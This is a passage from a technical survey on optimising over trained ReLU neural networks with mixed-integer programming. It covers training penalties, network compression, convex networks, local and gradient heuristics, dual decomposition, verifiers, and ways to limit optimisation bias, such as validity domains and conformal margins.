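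$$R_{\text{stable}}=\frac1N\sum_j\min\big(\max(0,-L_j),\,\max(0,U_j)\big),$$

$$R_{\text{gap}}=\frac1{|B|}\sum_{i\in B}\big(f(x_i)-V(x_i)\big).$$

The first penalises wide pre-activation bounds and therefore large big-M constants. The second measures how far each neuron is from being stable and is zero for stable neurons. In the third, $B$ is a small sample of training points, and $V(x_i)$ is the lowest output that the LP relaxation allows when the input is fixed at $x_i$. The exact encoding has only one possible output for a fixed input, so any difference between $V(x_i)$ and $f(x_i)$ comes from the relaxation. This version suits minimisation, while maximisation uses the highest relaxed output minus $f(x_i)$.

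The controller with two power levels illustrates the penalties. Without the circuit limit, its neurons have bounds $[-1.5,\,0.5]$ and $[-1,\,1]$. Both intervals have width 2, so $R_{\text{width}}=2$. The distances to stability are 0.5 and 1, so $R_{\text{stable}}=0.75$. At the action $(1,\,0.2)$, the relaxation allows an output of 1.8 where the network gives 0.8, which adds 1.0 to the gap penalty for maximisation.

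Training needs the gradient of each penalty with respect to the weights. Interval arithmetic consists of sums, products and maxima, so standard training software can differentiate the first two penalties at the cost of one extra pass through the network. The gap penalty requires solving a linear program for each sampled point. The solver also returns a dual variable $\nu_j$ for each neuron's equality, which is the rate at which the optimum changes when the right-hand side of that equality changes. The gradients follow directly:

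$$\frac{\partial V}{\partial b_j}=\nu_j,\qquad \frac{\partial V}{\partial W_{jk}}=\nu_j\,h_k^*,$$

where $h_k^*$ is the relaxed output of neuron $k$ in the previous layer. These formulas treat the big-M constants as fixed, although they also depend on the weights. Adding $R_{\text{width}}$ roughly makes up for the omission, and this is Tsay's reason for combining the two.

### How much the penalties save and what they cost

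Tsay tested the penalties on networks that imitate three standard test functions (Himmelblau, peaks and Ackley), each with several local minima. The time limit for these tests was 1,800 seconds. Tsay also tested the penalties on a facility location problem, in which a firm decides which of 50 or 75 sites to open before it knows the demand. The network for this problem predicts 50 points of the cost distribution instead of a single cost.

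| Problem | Hidden layers | Penalty and $\lambda$ | Time without penalty | Time with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Himmelblau, 2 inputs | 5 × 25 | width, 0.001 | over 1,800 s | 0.23 s |
| Ackley, 2 inputs | 5 × 25 | width and gap, 0.0001 | over 1,800 s | 2.5 s |
| Ackley, 5 inputs | 5 × 50 | width and gap, 0.0001 | over 1,800 s | 0.52 s |
| Facilities, 50 sites | 5 × 25 | width, 0.01 | 702 s | 0.19 s |
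| Facilities, 75 sites | 5 × 25 | width, 0.01 | 1,395 s | under 1 s |

The largest reductions on the test functions reached four orders of magnitude. Deep networks benefited most, since problems with two layers of 25 neurons took only two to four seconds even without the penalty.

In harder cases, penalising only the width of the bounds or only the relaxation gap is not enough. On the two-input Ackley function, with five layers and $\lambda=0.0001$, the solver took 470 seconds with the width penalty alone. The gap penalty alone nearly eliminated the gap at the sampled level but left all 125 neurons unstable, and the solver took 592 seconds. With both penalties, it took 2.5 seconds.

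The drop in accuracy depends strongly on $\lambda$. The next table gives the test error of the five-layer networks as a multiple of the error without a penalty, averaged over the three test functions with two inputs. It includes the L1 penalty, a common general-purpose choice that adds up the absolute values of all weights and biases.

| Penalty | $\lambda=0.0001$ | $\lambda=0.001$ | $\lambda=0.01$ | Training time |
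|---|---|---|---|---|
| Width | 0.78 | 1.75 | 11.0 | 1.7 to 2.5 times |
| Stability | 0.80 | 1.34 | 6.5 | 1.9 to 3.0 times |
| Gap | 0.90 | 2.17 | 33.1 | 9 to 11 times |
| Width and gap | 0.89 | 3.75 | 42.9 | 5 to 10 times |
| L1 | 32.9 | 352 | 1,493 | 1.2 to 1.7 times |

At the lowest setting, the first four penalties reduced the error. The L1 figures look worse than they need to because the L1 penalty is a sum over all parameters while the others are averages, so the same $\lambda$ makes it much stronger.

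A very short solving time can be a sign that the network predicts poorly. In the facility problem with 50 sites, L1 at $\lambda=0.01$ cut the time for the two smaller architectures to 0.03 seconds but made the prediction error about ten times as large. The networks had become almost constant, so they were trivial to optimise but useless. Tsay therefore also compares networks with almost the same prediction error. With three layers, the L1 network took 0.54 seconds and the width-penalised one took 0.10 seconds.

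These networks had at most 250 hidden neurons. In much deeper networks, interval arithmetic gives such loose bounds that penalising those bounds may be less effective. The gap penalty also acts only at the sampled points, so a small gap there doesn't guarantee a small gap for the whole problem.

### Removing linear regions after training

Plate, Ganzer and colleagues (2026), in *Optimization with Region-Reduced ReLU Neural Networks*, simplify a network that is already trained. Their method looks for neurons that rarely change state and removes the boundaries they create between linear regions. It runs the network on a large sample of inputs and then proceeds as follows:

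1. Compute pre-activation bounds with linear programs and delete the neurons that are provably always inactive.
2. Find neurons that are active on at most 10% of the sample. Lower each one's bias until it is inactive on the whole sample, provided that the shift is at most 30% of the neuron's observed range, and delete it. Adjust the biases of the next layer to correct the average error.
3. Merge pairs of neurons in the same layer whose outputs are almost proportional and which are nearly always active together.
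4. Find neurons that are active on at least 90% of the sample, raise their biases in the same way, and fix their binary variables at 1.

The 10% threshold can matter a great deal, because a neuron that is rarely active may be active at the optimum. In the two-device controller, the first neuron is active only when $a_1+a_2$ exceeds 1.5, which happens for 12.5% of possible actions. A threshold of 15% would allow the method to delete this neuron, since the necessary shift is only a quarter of its range. The best action would then appear to be $(1,0)$, worth 1 on the original network, instead of $(1,1)$, worth 1.5.

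Step 4 carries a different risk because fixing $z=1$ in the big-M encoding forces the pre-activation to be nonnegative, which excludes any unsampled input at which the shifted neuron would still be inactive.

On the peaks function, with a network of five layers of 25 neurons, the method reduced the average number of linear regions from 6,717 to 5,670 in under three seconds. Solving time fell from 147 to 49 seconds. Supplying LP bounds to the original network had the same effect on solving time, and doing both reduced it to 20 seconds. The variance explained by the network fell from 99.97% to 98.75%.

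However, the number of regions does not reliably measure difficulty. The same architecture trained with a weak L1 penalty had more regions (8,560) but took only 10 seconds.

The largest gains came from a network that predicts the output of biomass gasification. The table shows results for networks with eight layers of 30 neurons. Each row covers five networks, all with LP bounds, and the total time includes compression. The pruned networks have 20% fewer neurons, and the "student" is a network of that smaller size trained to imitate the original.

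| Original training | Network | Solved within 2 hours | Average total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | Original | 0 of 5 | 7,213 s |
| | Region-reduced | 5 of 5 | 53 s |
| | Pruned and fine-tuned | 5 of 5 | 1,678 s |
| | Student | 3 of 5 | 18,915 s |
| L1 penalty | Original | 5 of 5 | 10 s |
| | Region-reduced | 5 of 5 | 16 s |
| | Pruned and fine-tuned | 5 of 5 | 1,609 s |
| | Student | 5 of 5 | 33,999 s |

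Without the L1 penalty, the region-reduced networks led to better decisions than the more accurate originals. When evaluated on the original networks, these decisions scored 0.47% higher on average than the best ones the solver found by searching the originals for two hours. But the L1 penalty during training helped more than any compression afterwards. With the penalty, region reduction saves time overall only if one solves several problems with the same network, because compression takes longer than the time it saves on a single problem.

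Plate and colleagues also embedded three networks in a model for planning aviation fuel production, which already had 5,325 continuous and 45 binary variables. Over 14 scenarios, for networks trained with the L1 penalty, region reduction shortened solving times by about 40% with one hidden layer and 50% with two. The cost of the resulting plans was typically within 1% of the reference.

Some scenarios became infeasible, though. One network predicts how a product divides among hydrocarbons, and the model calculates the last share as the remainder so that the shares add up to one. If the compressed network slightly overestimates the other shares and their sum exceeds one, the remainder is negative and no plan is feasible. A small average error is therefore not enough when a network's output enters a constraint, and one should test the compressed network in the full model.

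Pruning did badly in this model, with most problems unsolved at the time limit. This doesn't contradict the advertising study, which removed individual weights from much larger networks and fine-tuned them for up to 200 passes. Here, pruning removed whole neurons from networks that were already small, and at most 25 passes of fine-tuning followed.

### Networks that are convex by design

Input-convex neural networks, which Amos, Xu and Kolter introduced in 2017, avoid the binary variables altogether for minimisation. Each hidden layer after the first computes

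$$h^l=\max(0,\;W^lh^{l-1}+V^lx+b^l),\qquad W^l\ge0 .$$

The weights in $W^l$ that connect one hidden layer to the next and the output weights on the last hidden layer must be nonnegative. The weights in $V^l$, which connect the input directly to each layer, may have any sign. One way to enforce the restriction is to set any negative entry of $W^l$ to zero after each training step.

A function is convex if, between any two points, its graph never rises above the straight line that joins them. The pre-activations in the first layer are affine and therefore convex. The maximum of a convex function and zero is convex, and so is a sum of convex functions with nonnegative weights. Adding the affine term $V^lx+b^l$ preserves convexity. Every neuron is therefore convex in $x$, and so is the output. The argument fails if a weight in that sum is negative, because multiplying a convex function by a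 negative number makes it concave.

As in the earlier two-neuron cost example, minimising such a network requires only the constraints $h\ge g$ and $h\ge0$ for each neuron. If the decisions are continuous and the other constraints are linear, the problem is a linear program. If some decisions are integers, it is still a MILP, but the network adds no binary variables. Tsay cites work that used this formulation to turn the optimisation step of a two-stage planning problem into a linear program.

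For maximisation, the function must be concave instead, as revenue often is when each additional unit of spending earns less than the one before. One then trains the network on negative revenue and minimises its output.

If the true function isn't convex, the restriction causes an error that no amount of data can remove. Suppose that a cost is 2, 1, 2, 0 and 2 at $x=0,1,2,3,4$, with straight lines in between. This is 2 minus the output of the earlier four-neuron network. If a convex function $q$ is within $\varepsilon$ of the cost everywhere, then

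$$2-\varepsilon\;\le\;q(2)\;\le\;\frac{q(1)+q(3)}{2}\;\le\;\frac{(1+\varepsilon)+(0+\varepsilon)}{2}=0.5+\varepsilon,$$

so $\varepsilon$ is at least 0.75. A convex function that achieves this error must have the values 1.75, 1.25 and 0.75 at $x=1$, 2 and 3. Without further constraints it leads to the right decision, $x=3$. But if a safety limit requires $x\le2$, the solver chooses $x=2$ and proves it optimal for the network, although the true cost there is 2 and the cost at $x=1$ is only 1.

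Training an ordinary network of similar size therefore gives a useful comparison. If the ordinary network predicts held-out data clearly better, and adding neurons to the convex network doesn't close the gap, the function is probably not convex and the binary variables are worth the extra solving time.

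## What to do when the network is too large for an exact solution

Even with tight bounds and a well-chosen network, a solver can run out of time before it closes the optimality gap. The user can then use the unfinished result or switch to a method that handles larger networks but usually cannot prove optimality.

### Stopping the solver early

Suppose the solver stops after its first linear program on the two-device controller with the circuit limit $a_1+a_2\le1.2$. The relaxation's solution is the action $(1,\,0.2)$ with a bound of 1.80, and running the network on that action gives 0.8. The action respects the circuit limit and achieves at least $0.8/1.8$, or 44%, of the best possible value. The true optimum is 1, so the action actually achieves 80%, but the first linear program doesn't prove this.

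A wide gap can mean a poor incumbent, a loose bound or both. Here the incumbent is 0.2 below the optimum and the bound is 0.8 above it. The percentage gap that solvers report can also mislead, because it depends on where zero lies on the output scale. Subtracting 0.7 from every output would not change any decision, but it would raise the gap from 125% to 1,000% of the incumbent.

The solver can show which of two controller designs is better before it finishes either problem. If the bound for the second design is 0.7, the first is better according to the networks' predictions.

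If the constraints limit the network's output, the solver may stop without finding a feasible solution, which does not prove that none exists. If the network appears only in the objective, one can supply any allowed input as a starting solution. This is worth doing because the solver may not find one on its own. In *Optimizing Objective Functions from Trained ReLU Neural Networks via Sampling* (Perakis and Tsiourvas, 2022), the solver sometimes found no solution in an hour with partition-based formulations of random networks with two layers of 100 neurons, even though every input between 0 and 1 was allowed.

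Supplying a starting solution fixed this and improved the final value of the ordinary MILP by 4% on average. With 500 inputs, three stronger formulations all finished at exactly 3.7529, which suggests none of them improved on the starting solution. A local search reached 5.00 on the same network.

### Moving from one linear region to the next

Local searches solve linear programs for only some of the network's linear regions. They obtain each region's linear program by fixing the MILP's binary variables at the neurons' current states.

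Perakis and Tsiourvas's method picks a random input, solves the linear program for its region and then searches the regions that meet at the solution. At that solution, some neurons have a pre-activation of exactly zero, so they could count as active or inactive. The method frees only those neurons' binary variables and solves the resulting small MILP. It repeats this from each better point until no adjoining region contains a better one, and then draws a new random input.

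In the controller, both neurons are inactive wherever $a_1<a_2$ and the circuit limit holds, so the output there is zero. If the linear program returns $(0.6,\,0.6)$, neuron 2 is at its switching point, and freeing its variable leads directly to the optimum $(1,0)$. But the program may equally return $(0,1)$, where neither neuron is at its switching point. The search then stops with value 0 and must restart from another point.

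With unlimited random starts, the method finds the optimum with probability 1, but nothing indicates when it has done so. If the best region fills a share $p$ of the allowed inputs, $N$ samples all miss it with probability $(1-p)^N$, which tends to zero as $N$ grows. If the region fills a millionth of the space, a million samples all miss it 37% of the time. Perakis and Tsiourvas estimate how many samples are enough by fitting a smooth distribution to the best values of the sampled regions. The estimate is not a guarantee, because a network has finitely many regions and so the real distribution is not smooth.

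In 2024, Tong and colleagues replaced the small MILP with another linear program. After finding a region's best point, their search moves 1% further in the same direction, which usually takes it into the next region, and solves that region's linear program. It stops when the new region contains no better point. Each step takes less computation, but the search can miss a better point in an adjoining region that lies in another direction.

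Their search also chooses its starting points more carefully. The first is the solution of the LP relaxation. For the controller this is $(1,\,0.2)$, and solving the linear program for the region containing that point gives the optimum at once. To find later starting points, the method forces some neurons in the relaxation into the opposite state, favouring those whose relaxed binary variable differs most from their actual state.

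On 90 random networks with up to three layers of 500 neurons, with an hour for each method, this search beat Gurobi by at least 1% in 55% of cases and lost by that margin in 12%. Against the restricted-MILP search, it won by that margin in 64% of cases and lost in 12%. On networks with 100 inputs and two layers of 500 neurons, this search completed about 25 local searches per hour, while the restricted-MILP search completed only one.

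### Gradient steps with restarts

For still larger networks, even one linear program per region takes too long. The gradient method that Tong and colleagues published in 2025 needs only one forward and one backward pass through the network per step. The method keeps the best point found and, after a set number of very small improvements, restarts from a randomly shifted copy of that point.

The size of the shift affects how often a restart escapes a local optimum. In the earlier four-neuron network, a climb from below $x=2$ ends near $x=1$, while the best point is $x=3$. A shift with a standard deviation of 0.2 carries the search past $x=2$ in about one in 3.5 million restarts, compared with 31% of restarts for a standard deviation of 2.

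A second version adapts the step length to the linear regions. If a full gradient step changes neuron $i$'s pre-activation $g_i$ by $\Delta g_i$, the neuron switches after a fraction $-g_i/\Delta g_i$ of that step. The smallest positive fraction over all neurons gives the distance to the next region. When the gradient is weak and the planned step would cross too few regions, the method lengthens the step. For a gradient of length 0.01, it aims to cross about 100 regions. Lengthening the step helps in deep networks, where gradients tend to shrink if the weights are small.

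Tong and colleagues compared these two versions with ordinary projected gradient ascent and with the search that solves a linear program per region. The test networks had 10, 100 or 1,000 inputs, two to eight hidden layers and widths of 100, 1,000 or 10,000. There were 20 networks for each of the 36 sizes, and each run lasted two hours on one processor core. The largest networks had 80,000 neurons and about 710 million weights.

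- The linear-program search won in the three combinations with the smallest depth and width. It also became more competitive as the running time increased.
- The region-aware gradient method won on networks with six or eight layers. It did better than the simpler restart method with 100 or 1,000 inputs, and about as well with 10.
- With two layers, the simpler restart method did better than the region-aware one.
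- At a width of 10,000, restarts gave a smaller advantage over ordinary gradient ascent.

The two hours exclude the time spent tuning the gradient methods. Tong and colleagues tried 45 settings on five networks for five minutes each, which adds up to almost 19 hours for each method and network size. The comparison includes no upper bounds, so the best values found could still be far from optimal.

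A more serious limitation is that these networks all had random, untrained weights. Tong and colleagues consider random functions more representative than networks trained on a few particular functions. But training changes the regions and the gradients, so the ranking may differ for a network that predicts revenue or the value of an action. The 2024 study also tested one trained network, a digit classifier with two layers of 500 neurons. For each of 50 images, Tong and colleagues looked for the small change that most favours a wrong label. The linear-program search found a solution at least 1% better than Gurobi's for 68% of the images and at least 1% worse for 30%.

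The gradient tests used only lower and upper limits on each input. Other linear constraints turn each projection into a convex quadratic program, and integer decisions make the projection a discrete problem. A linear program for one region can include any linear constraint on the inputs. It can also limit the network's output, since the output is affine within that region.

*DCEmbed* (2026) describes a heuristic for networks that appear in constraints as well as in the objective. It writes the network as the difference of two convex functions, which for the four-neuron network are $h_1+3h_3$ and $2h_2+4h_4$. In a two-stage planning problem with the largest number of scenarios, the heuristic reached the best solution for the network about five times as fast as Gurobi's machine-learning package. Exact mixed-integer formulations were still 4.81% from the optimum at the time limit.

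### Dual decomposition

A different approach takes the network out of the MILP altogether. Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Mixed-Integer Optimization with Neural Constraints via Dual Decomposition*, give the network its own copy $u$ of the decisions $x$. With $f$ as a cost to minimise, the problem becomes

$$\min_{x,u}\;c\cdot x+f(u)\quad\text{subject to}\quad x\in X,\quad u\in C,\quad u=x.$$

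The set $X$ contains the decisions that satisfy the ordinary linear and integer constraints, and $C$ contains the inputs for which the network's output stays within its limits. The method then moves the equation $u=x$ into the objective:

$$c\cdot x+f(u)+\lambda\cdot(u-x)+\frac{\rho}{2}\lVert u-x\rVert^2 .$$

The last term penalises any distance between the two copies. The multipliers $\lambda$ act as prices on the remaining differences. The method repeats four steps:

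1. Fix $u$ and find the best $x$ in $X$ with a mixed-integer solver.
2. Fix $x$ and improve $u$ within $C$ by gradient steps or a similar method.
3. Replace $\lambda$ with $\lambda+\rho(u-x)$, which makes a lasting difference more expensive.
4. Stop when no component of $u$ differs from $x$ by $10^{-4}$ or more.

The mixed-integer problem does not encode the network's neurons, so its size does not depend on the network. The second step needs only the network's outputs and gradients, so the method also works with layers that have no exact linear encoding. Zeng and colleagues ran it on a network with 64 layers of 512 neurons in under 90 seconds.

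Their main test adjusts nine properties of unsafe water samples, within treatment budgets, so that a classifier rates as many samples as possible drinkable. They report that the method was 120 times as fast as a big-M formulation on the largest test case. The extended version of the paper gives 8.7 seconds, against at least 900 seconds for big-M, for 500 samples and a network with six layers of 128 neurons. A full encoding needs a copy of the network for each sample, or 384,000 ReLUs in total.

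The setup of this comparison favours decomposition. The samples interact only through the budgets, so the network part separates into 500 small problems. The mixed-integer part's only binary variables record the classifier's classifications, so it has no hard discrete choices of its own. The big-M runs used the solver SCIP with default settings and interval bounds, and SCIP was also trying to prove optimality, which the decomposition does not do. A second test, choosing which tree species to plant where, does involve discrete choices. In that test, the faster version of the decomposition took 0.4 to 6.5 seconds and SCIP took 111 to 860 seconds.

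### What the convergence proof establishes

Zeng and colleagues state a theorem that the two copies converge to the same point, which satisfies the first-order conditions for an optimum. The theorem assumes that $f$ is convex and that its gradient changes smoothly. ReLU networks generally meet neither condition, so the theorem does not cover the networks in the experiments.

The theorem also fails under its own assumptions, because they don't require $X$ and $C$ to intersect. If $X$ contains only 0 and 1, and $C$ contains the values from 0.4 to 0.6, the copies can never be equal. One step of the proof also has the wrong sign. The proof relies on a function decreasing, but the update of $\lambda$ increases it by $\rho\lVert u-x\rVert^2$.

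Even if the copies agree, the decision may not be the best one. For example, if the cost is the smooth, convex function $(u-0.4)^2$ and $x$ must be 0 or 1, the best decision is $x=0$, which has a cost of 0.16. Suppose the method starts from $u=1$ and $\lambda=0$, with $\rho=4$. The first step chooses $x=1$, the second moves $u$ to 0.8, and the third sets $\lambda$ to $-0.8$. The next round chooses $x=1$ again and moves $u$ to 0.93. The copies converge to 1, where the cost is 0.36, because the penalty for moving away from the current $u$ keeps the solver from switching to $x=0$.

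The returned $x$ satisfies the ordinary constraints, because a mixed-integer solver chose it from $X$. But the method enforces the limits on the network's output only at $u$, so $x$ can violate them. In the earlier temperature example, each extra unit of total power adds 5 degrees. If $u$ just meets the 70-degree limit and both power levels in $x$ are 0.0001 higher, the predicted temperature is 0.001 degrees too high. A network with steeper slopes would exceed its limit by more for the same difference between $u$ and $x$.

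If the method reaches its limit of 50 rounds before $u$ and $x$ agree, they can differ by any amount. In the experiments, only 40% of the runs with the smallest network converged in time, whereas all runs with the largest ones did. One should therefore always run the network on $x$ before using the decision. A small safety margin in the output limit can allow for the tolerance.

### Branch and bound without linear programs

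A neural network verifier is a program that either proves a property for every input in a given set or finds a counterexample. Verifiers keep the branch-and-bound search but replace the linear program in each branch with linear bound propagation. This takes mostly matrix multiplications, so a graphics processor (GPU) can process many branches at once.

For the controller, propagation gives

$$y\le0.5+1.25a_1+0.25a_2,$$

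which is at most 2.0 when each power level can be anywhere between 0 and 1. To include the circuit limit, one can add $\beta(1.2-a_1-a_2)$ to the right-hand side. For any $\beta\ge0$ this term is nonnegative on every allowed action, so the bound remains valid. With $\beta=0.25$, the bound becomes $0.8+a_1$, which is at most 1.80. This is the LP relaxation's optimum, found without a linear program.

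The verifier α,β-CROWN assigns multipliers $\beta$ to the conditions that branching creates, such as "neuron 1 is active". It adjusts these multipliers and α-CROWN's slopes together by gradient steps. A poor choice of $\beta$ loosens the bound, but the bound remains valid, so the search can still prove optimality. For small networks, α,β-CROWN also uses a MILP solver with pre-activation bounds from α-CROWN.

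A verifier checks whether a given bound holds, and repeated checks with different bounds can locate an optimum. After the first linear program, the controller's best value is known to lie between 0.8 and 1.8. Checking whether any action has a value above 1.3 halves that interval, and ten such checks reduce its width to about 0.001.

α,β-CROWN won the 2026 verification competition, according to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. In the main track it settled 3,164 of 3,373 questions, 1,982 with a proof and 1,182 with a counterexample. Vibecheck, which its developers created in two months with the coding agent Claude Code, came second with 3,108.

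The largest network in the competition had 138 million parameters, but some questions about it allowed changes to only a single pixel. Such narrow input ranges leave most neurons stable. Much smaller networks can be harder to verify. In tests by the proposer of another benchmark, α,β-CROWN left 2,994 of 60,000 questions about six image classifiers unresolved after 1,000 seconds each.

These proofs also depend on correct software. The competition recorded one incorrect or unsupported answer from α,β-CROWN and 94 from NeuralSAT, which came fourth. Ladner and colleagues hope to eventually require proofs that another program can check.

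Verifiers are less flexible than MILP solvers about constraints. Most competition problems let each input vary within fixed limits and place conditions on the outputs. The new VNN-LIB 2.0 format adds linear constraints and properties that involve several networks. One benchmark encodes binary decisions indirectly. It adds two ReLUs per input to produce a second output that is positive unless every input is 0 or 1, then requires that output to be at most zero.

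The same approach is also being used beyond verification. *GEAR* (2026) presents a GPU solver that uses linear bound propagation to find global optima of nonlinear problems with bounded continuous variables.

### Planning with estimated bounds

*BaB-ND* (Shen, Yu and colleagues, 2024) adapts this kind of search to robots that plan many steps ahead with a learned dynamics model. The method divides the box of possible action sequences into smaller boxes, samples actions in each and discards boxes whose estimated lowest cost exceeds the best cost found so far.

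Over many steps, proved bounds become too loose to discard anything. The method therefore takes each neuron's range from the sampled actions. It also stops propagating the bound at an intermediate layer and inserts the sampled ranges there. Stopping early would still give a valid bound if the ranges were proved, but sampled ranges can be too narrow, which can make the bound invalid.

In the controller without its circuit limit, neuron 1 is active for 12.5% of actions. There is a 26% chance that ten random samples include none of these actions. The method could then treat the neuron as inactive and discard the box that contains the best action. Shen and colleagues accept this risk because they want a good plan rather than a proof.

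The BaB-ND paper compares its method with a MILP on 36 combinations of model size and planning horizon, for the task of pushing an object to a target. Within 300 seconds, the MILP solver found an optimal plan in six cases, a suboptimal plan in three and no plan in the other 27. BaB-ND handled a model with over 500,000 parameters and a horizon of 20 steps.

This comparison leaves out the obstacles. In the full task, obstacles enter as penalties in the objective, so a plan with a low objective value could still touch one. Only the limits on each action are hard constraints.

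### Comparing the methods

The sizes in this table come from different problems, so they show what researchers have tried, not how the methods would compare on the same network.

| Method | Guarantee | Constraints | Largest size tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| MILP solver, stopped early | valid bound; any incumbent is feasible | linear and integer, on inputs and outputs | 28,896 ReLUs (blocking 100 items) |
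| Restricted MILP over adjoining regions | local optimum | linear, on inputs | 3 layers of 500, 1,000 inputs |
| One linear program per region | none | linear, on inputs | 8 layers of 10,000, 1,000 inputs |
| Gradient steps with restarts | none | limits on each input in tests | 8 layers of 10,000, 1,000 inputs |
| Dual decomposition | none for ReLU networks | linear and integer on $x$; output limits only on the copy $u$ | 64 layers of 512, 100 samples |
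| α,β-CROWN | proof if it finishes | mainly limits on each input and conditions on outputs | 138 million parameters |
| BaB-ND | none | limits on each action; the rest as penalties | over 500,000 parameters, 20 steps |

For a decision with hard operating constraints, an early-stopped MILP is the natural first choice, because its incumbent satisfies all of them. A local search can often find a better solution if the incumbent is poor, and bound propagation may tighten a loose bound.

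The incumbent and the bound can come from different methods. In the controller, the linear-program search finds an action worth 1, and propagation with $\beta=0.25$ proves that no allowed action is worth more than 1.80. The action therefore achieves at least 56% of the best possible value, although neither method solves the problem exactly.

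## Checking whether the optimum can be trusted

An exact solver finds the decision with the highest predicted value, and that prediction is usually too high. Suppose three options are all worth 0, and a model's estimates of them have independent, normally distributed errors with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the three averages 0.85. With 100 options the highest averages 2.5, and with a million it averages 4.9.

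Decision analysts call this the optimiser's curse. The effect shrinks as the true values of the options move further apart, as Smith and Winkler (2007) confirm in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*. It is also weaker when errors are similar at neighbouring inputs, as a network's usually are, because a million similar decisions then count as far fewer independent options. But *WingBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that search for better wing designs, points out that the overestimate grows with the variance of the errors. In that benchmark, the variance is largest away from the training data, and optimisation pushes the search in that direction.

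Let $t(x)$ be the true value of a decision and $x^*$ the decision that the solver returns. The optimisation bias is

$$f(x^*)-t(x^*),$$

a definition that Fang and Serra credit to Lombardi, Milano and Bartolini (2017), in *Empirical decision model learning*. If the network's prediction for every fixed decision is right on average over possible training sets, the bias can't be negative on average, because

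$$\mathbb E\big[\max_x f(x)\big]\;\ge\;\max_x\mathbb E[f(x)]\;=\;\max_x t(x),$$

and no decision is really worth more than $\max_x t(x)$. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) derives the bias in the same way for decisions optimised directly on a sample of data.

If the errors were equally large everywhere, the option with the highest prediction could still be the best choice, and only the forecast would disappoint. The decision itself suffers when the network is much less accurate in some places than in others. Suppose that the operators of the two-device controller have never used a total power above 1, and that the devices interfere with each other at full power:

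| Action | Predicted value | True value | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(1,0)$ | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| $(1,1)$ | 1.5 | 0.4 | 1.1 |

Without the circuit limit, gradient ascent from $(0.8,\,0.2)$ stops at $(1,0)$, while the MILP solver finds the global optimum at $(1,1)$ and proves that it is optimal. The extra predicted value at $(1,1)$ is an error in the network, so the MILP solver's decision is worse than the one from gradient ascent.

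### Keeping decisions near the data

A validity domain, also called a trust region, is an added constraint that keeps the decision close to the training data. The simplest is a box that limits each input to its observed range. In the example, the box doesn't exclude $(1,1)$, because each device has run at full power on its own.

The convex hull of the samples does exclude it. If the samples are $x^1,\dots,x^N$, the constraint is

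$$x=\sum_i\lambda_ix^i,\qquad \sum_i\lambda_i=1,\qquad \lambda_i\ge0 .$$

With samples at $(0,0)$, $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, the hull allows only actions with a total power of at most 1, and the solver returns $(1,0)$. Using the hull means assuming that the network is accurate everywhere between samples, which may be false if the data have gaps. Here, the hull contains $(0.5,\,0.5)$, an action that may never have been tried.

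*An Extended Validity Domain for Constraint Learning* (Zhu and Burer, 2024) forms the hull over inputs and outputs together. If $y^i$ is the recorded outcome of sample $i$, the method adds the constraint $f(x)=\sum_i\lambda_iy^i$. The paper's example minimises $(x-1.75)^2$ for $x$ between 0 and 4, using a straight line fitted to samples at 1, 1.75, 2.25 and 3 in place of the true function. Without a validity domain, the solver picks $x=0$, where the line predicts $-0.41$ and the true value is 3.06. The hull of the inputs alone gives $x=1$, with a prediction of 0.09 and a true value of 0.56. The joint hull gives $x=1.375$, with a prediction of 0.28 and a true value of 0.14.

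They compared four domains in 37,800 experiments on seven test functions, using neural networks and tree ensembles. One of the domains was an isolation forest, a set of trees that split the data at random. It treats a point as an outlier if a few splits are enough to separate it from the rest. The last column gives the range of median prediction errors at the chosen decision over the seven functions, for uniformly sampled data:

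| Domain | Added to the MILP | Error relative to the box |
|---|---|---|
| Box | two limits per input | 1 |
| Convex hull | one continuous variable per sample, one equality per input and one more | 0.61 to 1.00 |
| Isolation forest | constraints and binary variables for every tree | 0.25 to 1.47 |
| Joint hull | the same as the convex hull, plus one equality per output | 0.09 to 1.02 |

The hulls add no binary variables, but with 10,000 samples they add 10,000 other variables in dense constraints. In a separate test with five or ten inputs, runs with the isolation forest took hours, while runs with the other domains took seconds.

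A smaller prediction error does not imply a better decision, and Zhu and Burer did not report the true value that each decision achieved. The joint hull also forces the solver to reject any decision with a prediction higher than the best recorded outcome, even if the improvement is real, because a weighted average of recorded outcomes can't exceed the best one. One can enlarge either hull by a small distance, which may be necessary with 100 or more inputs, where new points almost never fall inside the hull of old ones. In most of the tests, enlarging the joint hull increased the prediction error.

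Zhu and Burer optimised weekly avocado prices in eight US regions, using boosted trees to predict demand. With only a price cap of \$2, the predicted profit was \$45.84 million, and seven of the eight prices were at the cap. Average revenue in an off-peak week had been \$31.10 million. The predicted profit fell to \$39.51 million with the box, \$38.02 million with the hull and \$32.54 million with the joint hull. What these prices would have earned is unknown, but more than a quarter of the original forecast depended on allowing solutions outside the joint hull.

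### Averaging networks and retraining

An ensemble replaces the network with the average of several networks, trained from different starting points or on different samples of the data. If the errors of 25 networks were independent, averaging would reduce the standard deviation of the error to a fifth. But networks trained on the same records share many errors. All of them could overestimate the output at $(1,1)$ if no record covers that point.

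For a learned constraint, the MILP can instead require most of the networks to predict a feasible outcome. Ovalle, Biegler and colleagues tested this with up to 50 networks of 64 ReLUs each in *Conformal Mixed-Integer Constraint Learning with Feasibility Guarantees* (2025). For the largest ensemble, the MILP encodes 3,200 ReLUs and adds a binary variable per network to record which ones must satisfy the constraint.

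If one can measure the true value of a proposed decision, in a simulator or an experiment, retraining attacks the bias directly:

1. Solve the MILP and measure the true value of the decision it returns.
2. Add the result to the training data and retrain the network.
3. Repeat until prediction and measurement agree, and keep the best decision measured so far.

In the example, the measurement in the first round would show that $(1,1)$ is worth only 0.4. Retraining doesn't enlarge the MILP, but every round needs new pre-activation bounds, a new solve and a new measurement. Retraining also corrects overestimates more reliably than underestimates. If the network wrongly gives a good decision a low value, the solver never returns it, so nobody measures it. Measuring some decisions with lower predicted values reduces this risk.

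### Conformal prediction for learned constraints

Conformal prediction sets a safety margin from a model's errors on data held back from training. With 200 held-back points and a target of 90% coverage, the margin is the 181st smallest error. If a new point comes from the same source as the 200, its error is equally likely to take any of the 201 places in the ranking. The chance that it is among the lowest 181, and so within the margin, is at least $181/201$, or just over 90%. This holds for any model and any distribution of the data, though a poor model will have a wide margin.

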